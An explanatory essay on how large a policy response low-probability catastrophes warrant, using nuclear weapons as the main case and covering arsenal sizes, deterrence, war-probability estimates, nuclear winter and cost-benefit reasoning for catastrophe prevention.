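# How large a response a low-probability catastrophe calls for, with nuclear weapons as the main case

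## The question, and why nuclear weapons are the standard case

A low-probability catastrophic risk is one that is unlikely to happen in any given year but would kill millions of people or more if it did, such as a nuclear war or the impact of a large asteroid. Governments have few past cases to help them decide how much to do about such risks, and the possible harm is so great that almost any expense can look reasonable. Most of the evidence on how to make that decision comes from nuclear weapons, because states have lived with them since 1945 and have tried almost every kind of response.

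Nine states have nuclear weapons. They held an estimated 12,187 warheads in January 2026, according to *World nuclear forces*, a chapter by Kristensen and Korda (2026) in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). About 9,745 of these were in military stockpiles and available for use, and the rest were retired and awaiting dismantlement. About 4,012 were deployed, meaning they were on missiles or at bases with operational forces. Between 2,100 and 2,200 of the deployed warheads were on high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American.

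| State | First test | Deployed | Usable stockpile | Total, with retired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1945 | 1,770 | 3,700 | 5,042 |
| Russia | 1949 | 1,796 | 4,400 | 5,420 |
| United Kingdom | 1952 | 120 | 225 | 225 |
| France | 1960 | 280 | 290 | 370 |
| China | 1964 | 34 | 620 | 620 |
| India | 1974 | 12 | 190 | 190 |
| Pakistan | 1998 | 0 | 170 | 170 |
| North Korea | 2006 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
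| Israel | n/a | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| World | | 4,012 | 9,745 | 12,187 |

The world total of nuclear warheads stood above 70,000 in the 1980s, according to the review *Extinction of the human species*. It is still falling, but only because Russia and the United States are taking apart old warheads. The usable stockpile grew by about 130 in the year to January 2026. Russia accounts for 91 of those, but Kristensen and Korda attribute that increase largely to a revision of their own estimate, so the real growth was probably modest. They expect growth to speed up.

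Even a fraction of these weapons could cause an unprecedented disaster. *Extinction of the human species* reports estimates by Xia and colleagues that a war between India and Pakistan would kill more than 2 billion people, and one between Russia and the United States more than 5 billion, as smoke from burning cities dimmed the sun and harvests failed. Reisner and colleagues expect less soot and a milder outcome. Scouras (2019), in *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk*, accepts that billions could die but sees no credible scenario in which humanity goes extinct.

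The diplomatic response looks small beside those figures. On 19 November 2026 Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and reaffirmed the statement of Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, according to the European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility*. The early steps that the think tank considers feasible are smaller still. The three countries could warn one another before they launch certain missiles, and China could open a round-the-clock communications centre like those in Washington and Moscow.

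Much of what states have agreed on about nuclear war consists of hotlines, notifications, numerical limits and inspections. One reading is that governments have never taken the danger seriously. Another is that these measures are about the right size, given how unlikely nuclear war is in any year and how little anyone could gain by doing more. Choosing between these readings requires deciding what a response should be proportional to.

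### What a response can be proportioned to

Risk analysts usually measure a danger by its expected loss, which is the probability of an outcome multiplied by the harm it would do. In The Latecomer's *Decreasing the Risk of Nuclear War Is Hard, but Possible*, Matthew Gentzel and Matthew Southey give the example that a 10 percent chance of losing $100 and a 50 percent chance of losing $20 both have an expected loss of $10. They add that nobody can feel the difference between a 2 percent and a 0.1 percent annual chance of nuclear war, even though we should expect a war within a lifetime at 2 percent and expect to avoid one for centuries at 0.1 percent.

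A government can match its spending to the expected loss, base it on the worst case regardless of probability, or judge each available measure by how much loss it would prevent for its cost. People who call a response disproportionate often do not say which of these standards they are using, though the choice matters a good deal.

Suppose, with all numbers invented for this example, that a danger has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of killing 10 million people. The government will pay up to $10 million for each life it can expect to save, a figure economists call the value of a statistical life. The expected loss is 10,000 lives a year, or $100 billion, and the worst case is a loss of $100 trillion. The government can choose from three measures.

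| Measure | Yearly cost | Effect | Expected deaths prevented per year | Value of the deaths prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline | $50 million | Lowers the probability by a hundredth | 100 | $1 billion |
| Shelters | $80 billion | Lower the death toll by a tenth | 1,000 | $10 billion |
| Complete removal | $500 billion | Ends the danger | 10,000 | $100 billion |

A government that matches its spending to the expected loss has a budget of $100 billion, which is enough to buy both the shelters and the hotline. If it considers only the worst case, it pays for complete removal, since $500 billion is a small fraction of $100 trillion, and it would do so even if the chance of the catastrophe were one in a million. If it compares what each measure achieves with what it costs, it buys only the hotline, which returns twenty times its cost. The shelters return an eighth of their cost and complete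 removal a fifth.

The cheapest measure does best on that last test because the expected loss is only the most that prevention could be worth. An ineffective measure is not worth buying, however grave the danger. The test does not favor small measures as such, since complete removal would pass easily if it cost $60 billion.

Judging measures by their results requires knowing those results, which is often difficult. The one-hundredth figure for the hotline was an assumption, and no one has measured the figure for a real hotline. Scouras warns that for many proposals, including cuts in arsenals, analysts often cannot tell whether they would raise or lower risk overall. Reasoning from the worst case requires no probability, which is much of its appeal when experts disagree so widely about nuclear war. But it gives no point at which to stop spending and no way to rank two dangers that could each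 kill billions.

A proportionate response is one whose cost matches the expected loss it prevents. A total response aims to remove any possibility of the catastrophe, whatever the cost, while a partial measure only reduces its probability or the damage it would do. Proportion concerns cost, while "total" and "partial" describe aims, so a partial measure can still waste money, as the shelters did, and ending a danger outright can be good value.

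### Deterrence, arms control and abolition

Deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening unacceptable retaliation. The threat is credible only if enough weapons would survive a first strike to carry it out, so the size of an arsenal is a poor guide to its deterrent effect. That effect depends on how many warheads would reach their targets. To get this number, Scouras starts with the total and subtracts the warheads in storage, those neither ready to launch nor safe from attack, those lost while the country rides out the first strike, and those that would malfunction or fail to get through enemy defenses.

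Strategists disagree about how large a nuclear arsenal has to be to deter an attack. In 1967 Robert McNamara, the US secretary of defense, held that the US arsenal had to be able to destroy a third of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. Advocates of minimum deterrence think hundreds of weapons are enough, and cite China and, to a lesser extent, Britain and France as examples.

Deterrence is an odd partial measure because it lowers the chance of an attack by keeping the catastrophe possible. It may also shift violence to a lower level, which scholars call the stability–instability paradox. As Gentzel and Southey describe it in The Latecomer, when two rivals both have nuclear weapons, nuclear war between them becomes less likely, but skirmishes and proxy wars become more likely because each side trusts that a minor provocation will not escalate. The fighting between India and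 Pakistan in May 2025 fits this pattern. India struck Pakistani air and missile bases that probably have nuclear roles, and both governments then took steps to avoid escalation. In SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), the institute's director, Karim Haggag, treats the conflict as a challenge to the logic of deterrence. A supporter of deterrence could answer that it was the reason both governments then held back.

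Whether the world's response to nuclear war is small or enormous also depends on how one judges deterrence. Hotlines and inspections cost little, but nuclear forces are expensive. The new American land-based missile, Sentinel, will cost about 81 percent more than its planners first projected, as Kristensen and Korda note, and SIPRI cites an estimate of $1.2 trillion for the planned US missile defense system, Golden Dome. Officials who defend such budgets regard them as the main protection against nuclear attack, while supporters of abolition believe much of the money pays for the weapons that create the danger.

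Arms control limits weapons, by agreement or reciprocal restraint, without abolishing them. The most recent major example was New START, which capped American and Russian deployed strategic warheads at 1,550 each until it expired in February 2026. Such agreements usually rely on verification, in which the parties use inspections, data exchanges and observation to check compliance. Arms control does not require any country to give up deterrence. In *The NPT Review Conference Must Address the Disarmament Deficit*, the Arms Control Association, an American advocacy group, proposed a freeze on strategic launchers and argued that it would not reduce any country's ability to deter a nuclear attack.

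Abolition, the total response to the nuclear danger, means eliminating all nuclear weapons and having the means to keep them from returning. Jonathan Schell made a famous case for it in *The Fate of the Earth* (1982). Scouras holds that nuclear risk cannot fall to zero unless the weapons are eliminated, and might not even then. The obvious reason is that states would still know how to build them, which makes the means to prevent their return essential to abolition.

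Many governments have already formally accepted abolition as their goal. The Arms Control Association points out that the parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 agreed by consensus at conferences in 1995, 2000 and 2010 that they have an obligation to eliminate nuclear weapons totally through practical steps. In 2017 a large group of states, none of them nuclear-armed, adopted a treaty that bans the weapons. The NPT rests on a bargain in which other states forgo nuclear weapons while those that have them move towards disarmament. That bargain is under strain. The NPT's review conference in May 2026 was the third in a row to end without an outcome document, and SIPRI reports that all nine nuclear-armed states are modernizing their arsenals. Often the same government holds abolition as its goal and pursues partial measures, and people have long disputed whether those measures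 lead towards abolition or have replaced it as the goal.

### Why this case is the standard one

Governments built the nuclear arsenals and could in principle dismantle them, so a total response is a real option to compare with partial ones. With volcanoes, governments can only prepare or accept the loss. The fall from more than 70,000 warheads to about 12,000 is evidence that political decisions can greatly change the size of the arsenals, whatever their effect on the probability of war.

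Unlike most things that might kill a billion people, nuclear weapons also have defenders, who mainly argue that the weapons have prevented wars between the great powers since 1945. If the defenders are right, abolition would lead to deaths as well as cost money.

The evidence for the claim is weak. A widely used graph, included in the US government's 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, plots wartime deaths since 1600 as a share of world population and shows them at their lowest in the nuclear era. Ice and colleagues, whose reanalysis Scouras summarizes, could not reproduce the graph from its stated source. They found that it joined incompatible databases and grouped the years into periods of unequal length. In their corrected version, annual deaths since the Second World War are comparable to those of many earlier periods. Quiet periods also tended to follow major wars long before nuclear weapons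 existed. These findings leave the defenders' claim unproven but do not refute it, since even a correct graph could at most show a correlation.

The case for a total response depends partly on disputed estimates of the damage, even for someone who counts only lives. As a rough calculation, suppose that a large conventional war kills 50 million people and that a nuclear war between Russia and the United States kills 5 billion, as one estimate puts it. Nuclear weapons would then have to prevent a hundred such conventional wars for every nuclear war they made possible, just to offset the deaths. If the nuclear war killed 50 million people instead, preventing one conventional war would be enough.

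There is also a long record to learn from, since states have tried numerical ceilings, inspections, launch notifications and crisis hotlines. Toda Peace Institute's *Nuclear Futures* adds the NPT, the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, nuclear-weapon-free zones and the 2017 prohibition. In *An Action Agenda for Renewing Action On the NPT's Disarmament Pillar*, the Arms Control Association credits the arms control process with smaller arsenals and reduced nuclear dangers. The smaller arsenals are easy to document, but the reduced danger is harder to establish because both sides have never used nuclear weapons in the same war, and that could reflect effective policy, luck or both. The record is most reliable on narrower matters, such as which commitments governments were willing to make and how long they kept them.

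Scouras stresses that the probability of nuclear war and the damage it would do are connected, because deterrence depends on leaders' fear that any nuclear use could end in a holocaust. A step that made nuclear war less deadly might therefore make them more willing to risk one. Not every danger has this connection, since better shelters would not make an asteroid more likely to strike.

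## Estimating the probability and the damage

The expected loss from nuclear war is hard to calculate because there is little data on either its probability or the harm it would cause. The only war in which anyone used nuclear weapons ended in 1945, and only one side had them. Analysts have tried to estimate the probability from the number of years without a nuclear war, from models of how one could begin, and from the judgments of experts and forecasters.

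### The record since 1945

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war for 81 years. By a statistical shortcut called the rule of three, if an event has not happened in n trials, its probability per trial is unlikely to exceed 3/n, at 95 percent confidence. For 81 years the limit is 3.7 percent a year. At that level of risk, the chance of 81 years without nuclear use in war would be (1 − 0.037)^81, or about 5 percent, so anyone who thinks the risk has been higher must also think the world has been very lucky.

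The rule gives no lower limit on the annual risk, since we would expect eighty-one years without nuclear war even if that risk were one in a million. It also treats all years alike, although the danger was plainly greater in October 1962 than in 1995.

Large wars are more common than nuclear wars and provide a longer record. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019) compares the wars of 1823 to 2003 with simulated histories in which the chance of a large war never changes. Most of the simulations contained a peace at least as long and as quiet as the one that followed the Second World War. Under the same model, the chance of a war with at least as many battle deaths as the Second World War is 43 percent per century. The chance of a large war may have changed in 1945, but the record is still too short to show it.

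### Models of how a war could start

A chain-of-events model breaks the path to nuclear war into steps, assigns a probability to each and multiplies them. This is useful because the early steps, such as crises and false alarms, have happened often enough to count. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) presents a model with 14 scenarios. According to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, which published the work, a state starts a nuclear war on purpose in six of them. In the other eight, a state wrongly believes that it is under nuclear attack and retaliates. The researchers also collected 60 historical incidents that may have threatened nuclear war, the latest being the false missile alert in Hawaii in 2018.

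In *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) estimated the risk of Russia or the United States launching in response to a false alarm, and considered no other causes. They used fault trees, which are diagrams of the failures that must combine to cause an accident, and assumed that alarms occur at random with a constant average rate. Their median estimate was 0.9 percent a year, with a 90 percent range from 0.02 to 7 percent. The range is so wide partly because governments have released little data. In an appendix, they note that there are few public figures on how often officers in either country have had to confer about a possible attack.

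A single step in the calculation, such as the chance that a crisis leads to war, can decide the result. John F. Kennedy said that during the Cuban missile crisis he had put the chance of war between one in three and even. Twenty-six years later, his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put it at no more than 1 in 100. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a crisis that serious comes once every 50 years. Kennedy's figures then imply an annual risk of 0.7 to 1 percent, and Bundy's implies 0.02 percent at most. Scouras thinks one could argue for either estimate, depending on how one interprets the close calls during the crisis.

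The best-known of these involved a Soviet submarine with a nuclear torpedo, whose crew believed they were under attack. The Latecomer reports that the captain ordered the torpedo prepared, and that the chief of staff, Vasilii Arkhipov, either vetoed the attack or talked him out of it. This could be read as evidence that peace depended on one man's temperament, or that having a second senior officer aboard worked as a safeguard. A model needs the probability that an attack would be stopped at that point, and this incident isn't enough to estimate it.

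Other similar calculations give results near 1 percent a year. Martin Hellman, an engineer at Stanford, estimated in 2008 that the annual chance of a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis ending in nuclear use was between 0.2 and 1 percent. In *What Are the Odds?*, Lundgren (2013) considered deliberate escalation, accidents and conventional wars that turn nuclear, and put the chance of a nuclear war over the previous 66 years above 50 percent, or just over 1 percent a year if spread evenly. Hellman (2020) now prefers a simpler method for a first estimate, just accurate enough to tell whether the risk is acceptable. He still recommends detailed models for finding ways to reduce the risk, which is probably their better use.

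### Surveys and forecasts

In 2005 the office of Senator Richard Lugar asked specialists to estimate the probability of an attack involving a nuclear explosion somewhere in the world within ten years. The 79 replies ran from 0 to 100 percent. The most common answer was 1 to 9 percent, which only 18 people chose, with an odd second peak at 50 to 59 percent. Scouras faults the survey because it did not collect respondents' assumptions or reasoning and did nothing to control bias. He also doubts that anyone is an expert on everything such a question involves.

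Some individual estimates from those years can now be compared with what happened. In 2004 the political scientist Graham Allison and the former defense secretary William Perry each gave even odds that terrorists would set off a nuclear bomb within a decade. In 2007 the physicist Richard Garwin put the risk for an American or European city at 20 percent a year. If the risk had been that high every year, the chance of reaching 2026 without an attack would have been about 1.4 percent. Allison and Perry may still have been right, since even odds leave a 50 percent chance of no attack, but Garwin's figure now looks much too high.

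Forecasting tournaments and prediction markets improve on this by asking precise questions with deadlines and scoring the forecasts. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) argues that such forecasts can help governments manage escalation. But skilled forecasters disagree about nuclear war too. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) lists forecasts from the autumn of 2022, when many people feared that Russia would use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine. The forecasting group Samotsvety gave this a 16 percent chance within twelve months, and Good Judgment, a forecasting company, gave it 5 percent a few weeks later. Russia did not use one, but this favors the lower estimate only slightly, because both groups thought that outcome likely, at 84 and 95 percent respectively.

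Forecasts over longer periods also suggest an annual risk of a percent or two. In January 2024, users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 29 percent chance of a nuclear detonation in war before 2050. Vasco Grilo converts this to 1.31 percent a year in *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated?*.

| Estimate | Event | Annual probability |
|---|---|---|
| Rule of three | Any nuclear war | At most 3.7% |
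| Barrett and colleagues | US–Russian war by false alarm | 0.02% to 7%, median 0.9% |
| Hellman (2008) | Nuclear use in a Cuban-type crisis | 0.2% to 1% |
| Lundgren | Any nuclear war | Just over 1% |
| Metaculus users | Any detonation in war | 1.31% |
| Prediction markets in 2024, from The Latecomer | Any detonation except a test | About 2% |

The agreement around 1 percent is limited evidence that the figure is right, because the estimates draw on much of the same history and, as Scouras observes, people's guesses on this subject tend to settle at 1 or 50 percent. The estimates also cover different events. Metaculus users thought that if anyone used a nuclear weapon, there was an 11 percent chance of more than 1,000 detonations. Multiplying that by the 1.31 percent gives an annual risk of about 0.14 percent for a war on that scale. The Forecasting Research Institute asked about nuclear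 weapons killing more than 10 million people by 2045. Its median expert put the chance at 5 percent, and its median superforecaster (a person with an outstanding forecasting record) put it at 1 percent.

### Whether deterrence must fail in the end

If the annual probability of nuclear war, p, stays the same, the chance of at least one war in n years is 1 − (1 − p)^n. Here 1 − p is the chance of a year without nuclear war, and (1 − p)^n is the chance of n such years in a row.

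| Annual probability | Over 50 years | Over 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4.9% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 39% | 63% |
| 2% | 64% | 87% |

Rendall (2022), in *Nuclear war as a predictable surprise*, takes this reasoning to its limit by arguing that anything with a probability above zero is almost certain to happen eventually. He thinks the annual risk of nuclear war is closer to one in a hundred than one in a million. He accepts that skill has helped to keep the peace, as it does in aviation, where good pilots and sound aircraft make a crash on any one flight improbable, but planes still crash now and then. He thinks governments accept this risk because people alive today get the benefits of deterrence, while most of the expected harm falls on later generations. Each generation may therefore have a selfish reason to keep the weapons until the war happens.

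The formula assumes that the risk never changes and that one year's events don't affect the next year's risk. In The Strategist's *Is nuclear war inevitable?* (2022), the political scientist Joseph Nye objects that human affairs do not work like coin flips. He argues that war was less likely in 1963 because it had been so likely in 1962. He cites a calculation by Garwin in which the risk is 1 percent this year and falls by a fifth each year. The sum 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + ... never exceeds 5, so the chance of a nuclear war ever happening would be about 5 percent.

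Whether war is inevitable therefore depends on how quickly the risk falls. If it were 1 percent in the first year, half a percent in the second, a third of a percent in the third and so on, the sum of the yearly risks would grow without limit, and war would still be certain eventually. Yet the chance of war would be only about 5 percent within a century and 7 percent within a thousand years, so Rendall could be right about an unlimited future even if the next thirty generations were fairly safe.

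He allows for something like this himself, since he hopes states can hold the risk down until political or technological change removes the problem. The disagreement is over whether the risk is falling, and by how much. On Garwin's assumptions, it would be about 1 in 9,000 a year after two decades. Nobody has shown a decline like that, and the recent growth in usable stockpiles gives little reason to expect one. Still, if states could cut a steady risk from 1 percent to 0.1 percent a year, the chance of war over a century would drop from 63 percent to under 10 percent, leaving much more time for political or technological change.

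### How much damage a war would do

A nuclear war could involve one weapon or thousands. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that the US Congress requested, proposes that researchers study four cases, with 2,000, 400, 150 and 1 warheads. Even for a given number of warheads, some effects are easier to predict than others. Scouras explains that the United States ran its nuclear tests mainly to learn how to destroy Soviet targets, so it knows a lot about blast and cratering and much less about fire, the failure of power grids or the collapse of social order. He concludes that analysts can put a lower bound on the damage but cannot say how much worse it might be.

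The largest uncertainty is how much the smoke from burning cities would cool the planet, an effect known as nuclear winter. Its severity depends largely on how high the smoke rises. Rain and other processes remove soot from the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, but soot in the stratosphere can stay for years, long enough to ruin several harvests. According to *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025), scientists largely agree that a great deal of soot in the stratosphere would cool the whole planet, but they disagree about how much would get there.

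Grilo adjusted the results of two research groups to a common measure and found that one implies about 68 times as much soot in the stratosphere per kiloton as the other. If the higher figure is right, even a small arsenal could cause famine in countries far from the fighting, and that concern is behind a proposal to limit arsenals to about 50 warheads. If the lower figure is right, the blast and fires would still kill enormous numbers of people, but most of the world would probably be able to eat.

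University scientists have mostly predicted severe cooling, and the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons have mostly doubted it. Ross points out that this split goes back to the 1980s, when the astronomer Carl Sagan argued with Edward Teller of Lawrence Livermore, one of those laboratories. Ross suspects that the laboratories' interests have influenced their judgment. That may be so, but opponents of nuclear weapons also have a motive to favor the higher estimates, and knowing who employs a scientist does not establish whether the scientist's model of a burning city is right.

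The National Academies committee did no modeling of its own and did not side with either camp. It found the greatest uncertainty at the start of the sequence, in what would burn and what the fires would emit, and at the end, in how people and economies would react. Errors at each stage carry into the next, so estimates of deaths from famine are less certain than estimates of soot. A United Nations panel is due to report on the question in 2027.

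### Extinction, and the chance that the calculation is wrong

Estimates of the most extreme outcome differ far more than this. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance that nuclear war would cause an existential catastrophe within a century at about 1 in 1,000, or roughly 1 in 100,000 a year. Grilo puts the annual risk of human extinction from nuclear war at 5.93 × 10^−12, or 1 in 170 billion. Ord's estimate also covers a collapse from which civilization never recovers, but Grilo thinks that outcome very unlikely as well, and the difference in definitions cannot explain most of the more than millionfold gap.

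Grilo multiplies the 1.31 percent annual chance of a detonation by a 4.22 percent chance that the resulting war would leave the world unable to grow enough food, and then by a one-in-a-million chance that such a famine would kill everyone. This gives an annual extinction risk of 5.53 × 10^−10. He then takes the geometric mean (the square root of the product) of this figure and a much lower one, 6.36 × 10^−14, which he derived from the death tolls of past wars. An ordinary average would have been about 47 times higher.

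The one-in-a-million step matters most. Keeping Grilo's chance of a global food shortage but assuming a 2 percent chance that the famine led to extinction or permanent collapse would give Ord's figure. So Grilo and Ord disagree about whether the survivors of the worst famine in history would recover, and no one has observed anything similar. They need not disagree much about how likely war is, or even about the soot.

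There is also a general reason for doubting very small probabilities. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculation gives the probability of a disaster only on the assumption that the calculation is sound. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose a report puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion. Suppose also that there is a one in a thousand chance that the report contains a serious flaw and, if it does, a one in a thousand chance of the disaster. The chance that the report is flawed and the disaster happens is then one in a million. That is a thousand times the report's figure, so almost all the risk comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

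Serious flaws are at least that common. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if every paper received the scrutiny that those in leading journals do. The fault can lie in the arithmetic, the underlying theory or the model that applies the theory to the case. At the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, designers who understood the physics well expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7. A safety study for a particle accelerator at Brookhaven put the risk of destroying the Earth below 2 in a billion a year, using an argument with about 30 steps. A 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would mean a 0.3 percent chance of a flaw somewhere. After the machine had run for five years, other researchers found a flaw in the argument. It had treated the Earth's survival as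 evidence of safety, although nobody would have been alive to observe the Earth's destruction.

If an estimate of one in a billion is wrong, the true risk could be much higher but only slightly lower. An error in a mid-range probability could go either way, so the argument has little effect on ordinary probabilities. In the paper's example, it might turn 10 percent into 10.001 percent. Models of nuclear war may well be badly wrong, but an estimate of 1 percent a year could be too high as easily as too low.

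The argument applies directly to Grilo's extinction figure. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that his calculation is badly flawed, and Ord's estimate is right in that case, the annual risk becomes about 1 in 100 million, which is some 1,700 times Grilo's figure but still a thousandth of Ord's. Grilo anticipates this objection. He agrees that a model giving a one-in-a-trillion chance of a recession in 2009 would have been absurd, but replies that recessions are familiar events, whereas he sees nothing in the history of war to suggest that a war could kill everybody. This is a fair reason to keep the estimate low, but it does not justify the confidence implied by a figure of 1 in 170 billion.

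Independent checks are the best remedy Ord and colleagues offer. If a second argument reaches the same conclusion in a different way, the conclusion is wrong only if both arguments are flawed. They also suggest having one team try to show that the danger is real while another tries to assess it neutrally.

### Acting on a wide range

None of these methods will produce a single reliable figure soon, so it is sensible to keep the whole range and see how the conclusions vary across it. Settling on a middle value too early can distort the answer. If the annual risk is equally likely to be 0.1 or 2 percent, averaging the two figures and then compounding gives a 65 percent chance of war over a century. The correct method is to compound each figure first and then average the results, which gives 48 percent.

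To illustrate, we can assume annual probabilities of 0.1 and 1 percent for a war between Russia and the United States, and death tolls of 50 million and 5 billion. These are round numbers, and the true values could lie outside these ranges.

| | 50 million deaths | 5 billion deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% a year | 50,000 expected deaths a year | 5 million |
| 1% a year | 500,000 | 50 million |

The highest figure is a thousand times the lowest, yet some decisions are the same in every case. At $10 million per life, a measure that costs $50 million a year has to save five lives a year to be worthwhile. Even in the mildest case, cutting the risk by one part in 10,000 would save that many. A program that cost $1 trillion a year and removed the danger completely would have to save 100,000 lives a year, which it would do in all but the mildest of the four cases. Better estimates would be worth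 paying for before deciding on the program, but would hardly matter for the cheaper measure.

This works only for a measure that analysts know reduces the risk. If the measure might raise the risk instead, a higher estimate of the danger increases its possible harm as much as its possible benefit.

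## Working out how much prevention is worth

Economists call the comparison of what a measure achieves with what it costs cost-benefit analysis. For a measure that makes a deadly catastrophe less likely, the basic formula is

benefit = fall in probability × deaths the catastrophe would cause × value of a statistical life.

Multiplying the first two terms gives the number of deaths the measure prevents on average. The third term comes from what people pay for small reductions in their own risk of dying. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to lower that risk by 1 in 10,000, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average. Economists estimate such sums by asking people what they would pay, or by observing what they spend on bike helmets and smoke alarms and how much extra employers pay for dangerous work. The US Department of Transportation's figure for 2021 was $11.8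 million, within a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million, according to Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*.

Suppose a catastrophe would kill all 330 million people in the United States, and saving a life is worth $10 million. A measure that lowered the probability by 0.1 percentage points would prevent 330,000 deaths on average, worth $3.3 trillion. If the measure lowered the probability by only one in a million, it would prevent 330 deaths on average, worth $3.3 billion. The benefit shrinks in proportion if the catastrophe would kill fewer people.

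| Share of Americans killed | Probability falls by 0.1 points | Probability falls by one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| All | $3.3 trillion | $3.3 billion |
| Five in nine | $1.8 trillion | $1.8 billion |
| One in ten | $330 billion | $330 million |
| One in a hundred | $33 billion | $33 million |

The formula uses the amount by which a measure reduces the probability of catastrophe, so a government can apply it without knowing exactly how likely the catastrophe is. But the reduction can't be larger than the original probability, and analysts have to estimate it because nobody could observe a reduction of one in a million.

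### A case for more spending in the United States

In *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004), the federal judge Richard Posner used the value of life to argue that people should be willing to pay a great deal to avoid extinction. Shulman and Thornley apply the method to a package of measures and conclude that the US government spends far too little. They count only catastrophes that would kill at least 5 billion people, and they mostly rely on Ord's estimates. Ord puts the chance within a century at 10 percent for an AI catastrophe, 3 percent for an engineered pandemic and 5 percent for a full-scale nuclear war. If the three are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 17 percent. Spread evenly over the century, that is 1.85 percent a decade, which gives the average American about a 1 percent chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years.

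Their package includes better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, a network to search wastewater for new pathogens, research on AI safety and several steps to reduce nuclear risk. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the chance of a global catastrophe in that time by at least 0.1 percentage points. They then choose cautious values for the rest of the calculation.

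| Step | Figure |
|---|---|
| Fall in probability over the decade | 0.1 points |
| Share of Americans killed | At least 5 in 9 |
| American deaths prevented on average | 181,500 |
| Value at $7 million a life | $1.27 trillion |
| Value after discounting for ten years at 7% | $646 billion |
| Cost | $400 billion |

Discounting reduces the value of later benefits, and the calculation places the whole benefit at the end of the decade and the whole cost at the start. About 80 percent of the benefit, or $517 billion, would go to Americans already alive. The paper's best guess is that the package would lower the probability by 0.5 percentage points. At that reduction, with each life valued at $11.8 million and a 3 percent discount rate, the benefits would be more than 20 times the cost.

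The weakest step is the estimate that the package would lower the probability of a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. To defend it, they ask the reader to imagine a large set of worlds that match ours as far as the evidence goes, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. This makes the claim clearer but adds no evidence for it. The estimate does leave some room for error, because on the cautious values the package breaks even at a reduction of 0.062 points, about a thirtieth of the risk they estimate for the decade. If the true risk were a tenth as large, the package would have to remove a third of it to break even, which would be much harder to believe.

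The result also applies more to pandemics than to nuclear war. About 94 percent of the roughly $320 billion in itemized costs is for biological threats, and a separate calculation supports that spending. One estimate puts the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at $16 trillion. If a pandemic that bad has a 1 percent chance of happening each year, cutting that chance by a fifth would be worth $32 billion a year, more than the annual cost of the biological measures.

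The nuclear measures, which include taking land-based missiles off hair-trigger alert, bringing the nuclear test ban into force and keeping AI out of the systems that control nuclear weapons, would cost at most $10 billion. By the same cautious calculation, they would be worth the money if they lowered the ten-year chance of a full-scale war by about 1 in 65,000, which is a third of 1 percent of Ord's estimate for the period. That reduction looks easy to achieve, but Shulman and Thornley acknowledge in a footnote that experts disagree about the measures' effects, and they claim broad agreement only that nuclear risk should receive more research and funding. The calculation is therefore a strong reason to find out which measures work, but a weaker reason to adopt all of them at once.

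### Whether to count the far future

Longtermists, who give great weight to how humanity's distant future goes, have a different argument for preventing catastrophes. They argue that extinction would be an overwhelming loss because it could prevent an enormous number of people from ever living good lives. Shulman and Thornley object that this argument "overshoots". If the loss is that large, even a minuscule reduction in the risk of extinction justifies extreme sacrifices by people alive now. A government that followed the argument might build underground colonies whose residents could never leave, or pay scientists large salaries to stay away from slightly risky research. To fund this, it would have to raise taxes and cut programs such as Social Security, and voters would soon remove it.

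They also think it would gain little by going so far. The measures that do most to prevent extinction, such as AI safety research and early detection of pathogens, already pass an ordinary cost-benefit test, and each measure leaves less risk for the next to remove. In their example, an engineered pathogen has a 10 percent chance of spreading beyond 1,000 people this decade and, if it does, a 10 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1 percent. Safer research would halve the first probability, and early detection would halve the second. Either one alone would remove half a percentage point, but adding the other would then remove only a quarter of a point.

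The two approaches differ on nuclear war. Ord thinks a full-scale nuclear war is 50 times as likely as one that destroys humanity's long-term potential. A government trying to save lives in the near term would therefore spend relatively more on nuclear risk than a government mainly concerned with the far future, which would move some of the money to AI and pandemics.

A refuge for a few thousand people would save almost none of those alive today, but the survivors might rebuild civilization. Shulman and Thornley would have the government fund refuges according to citizens' "altruistic willingness to pay", the amount they would give to uphold their moral commitments. If Americans were willing to contribute an average of $5 a year each, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges. Shulman and Thornley think longtermists could try to persuade citizens to give more, but should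 not ask the government to spend more than citizens are willing to pay.

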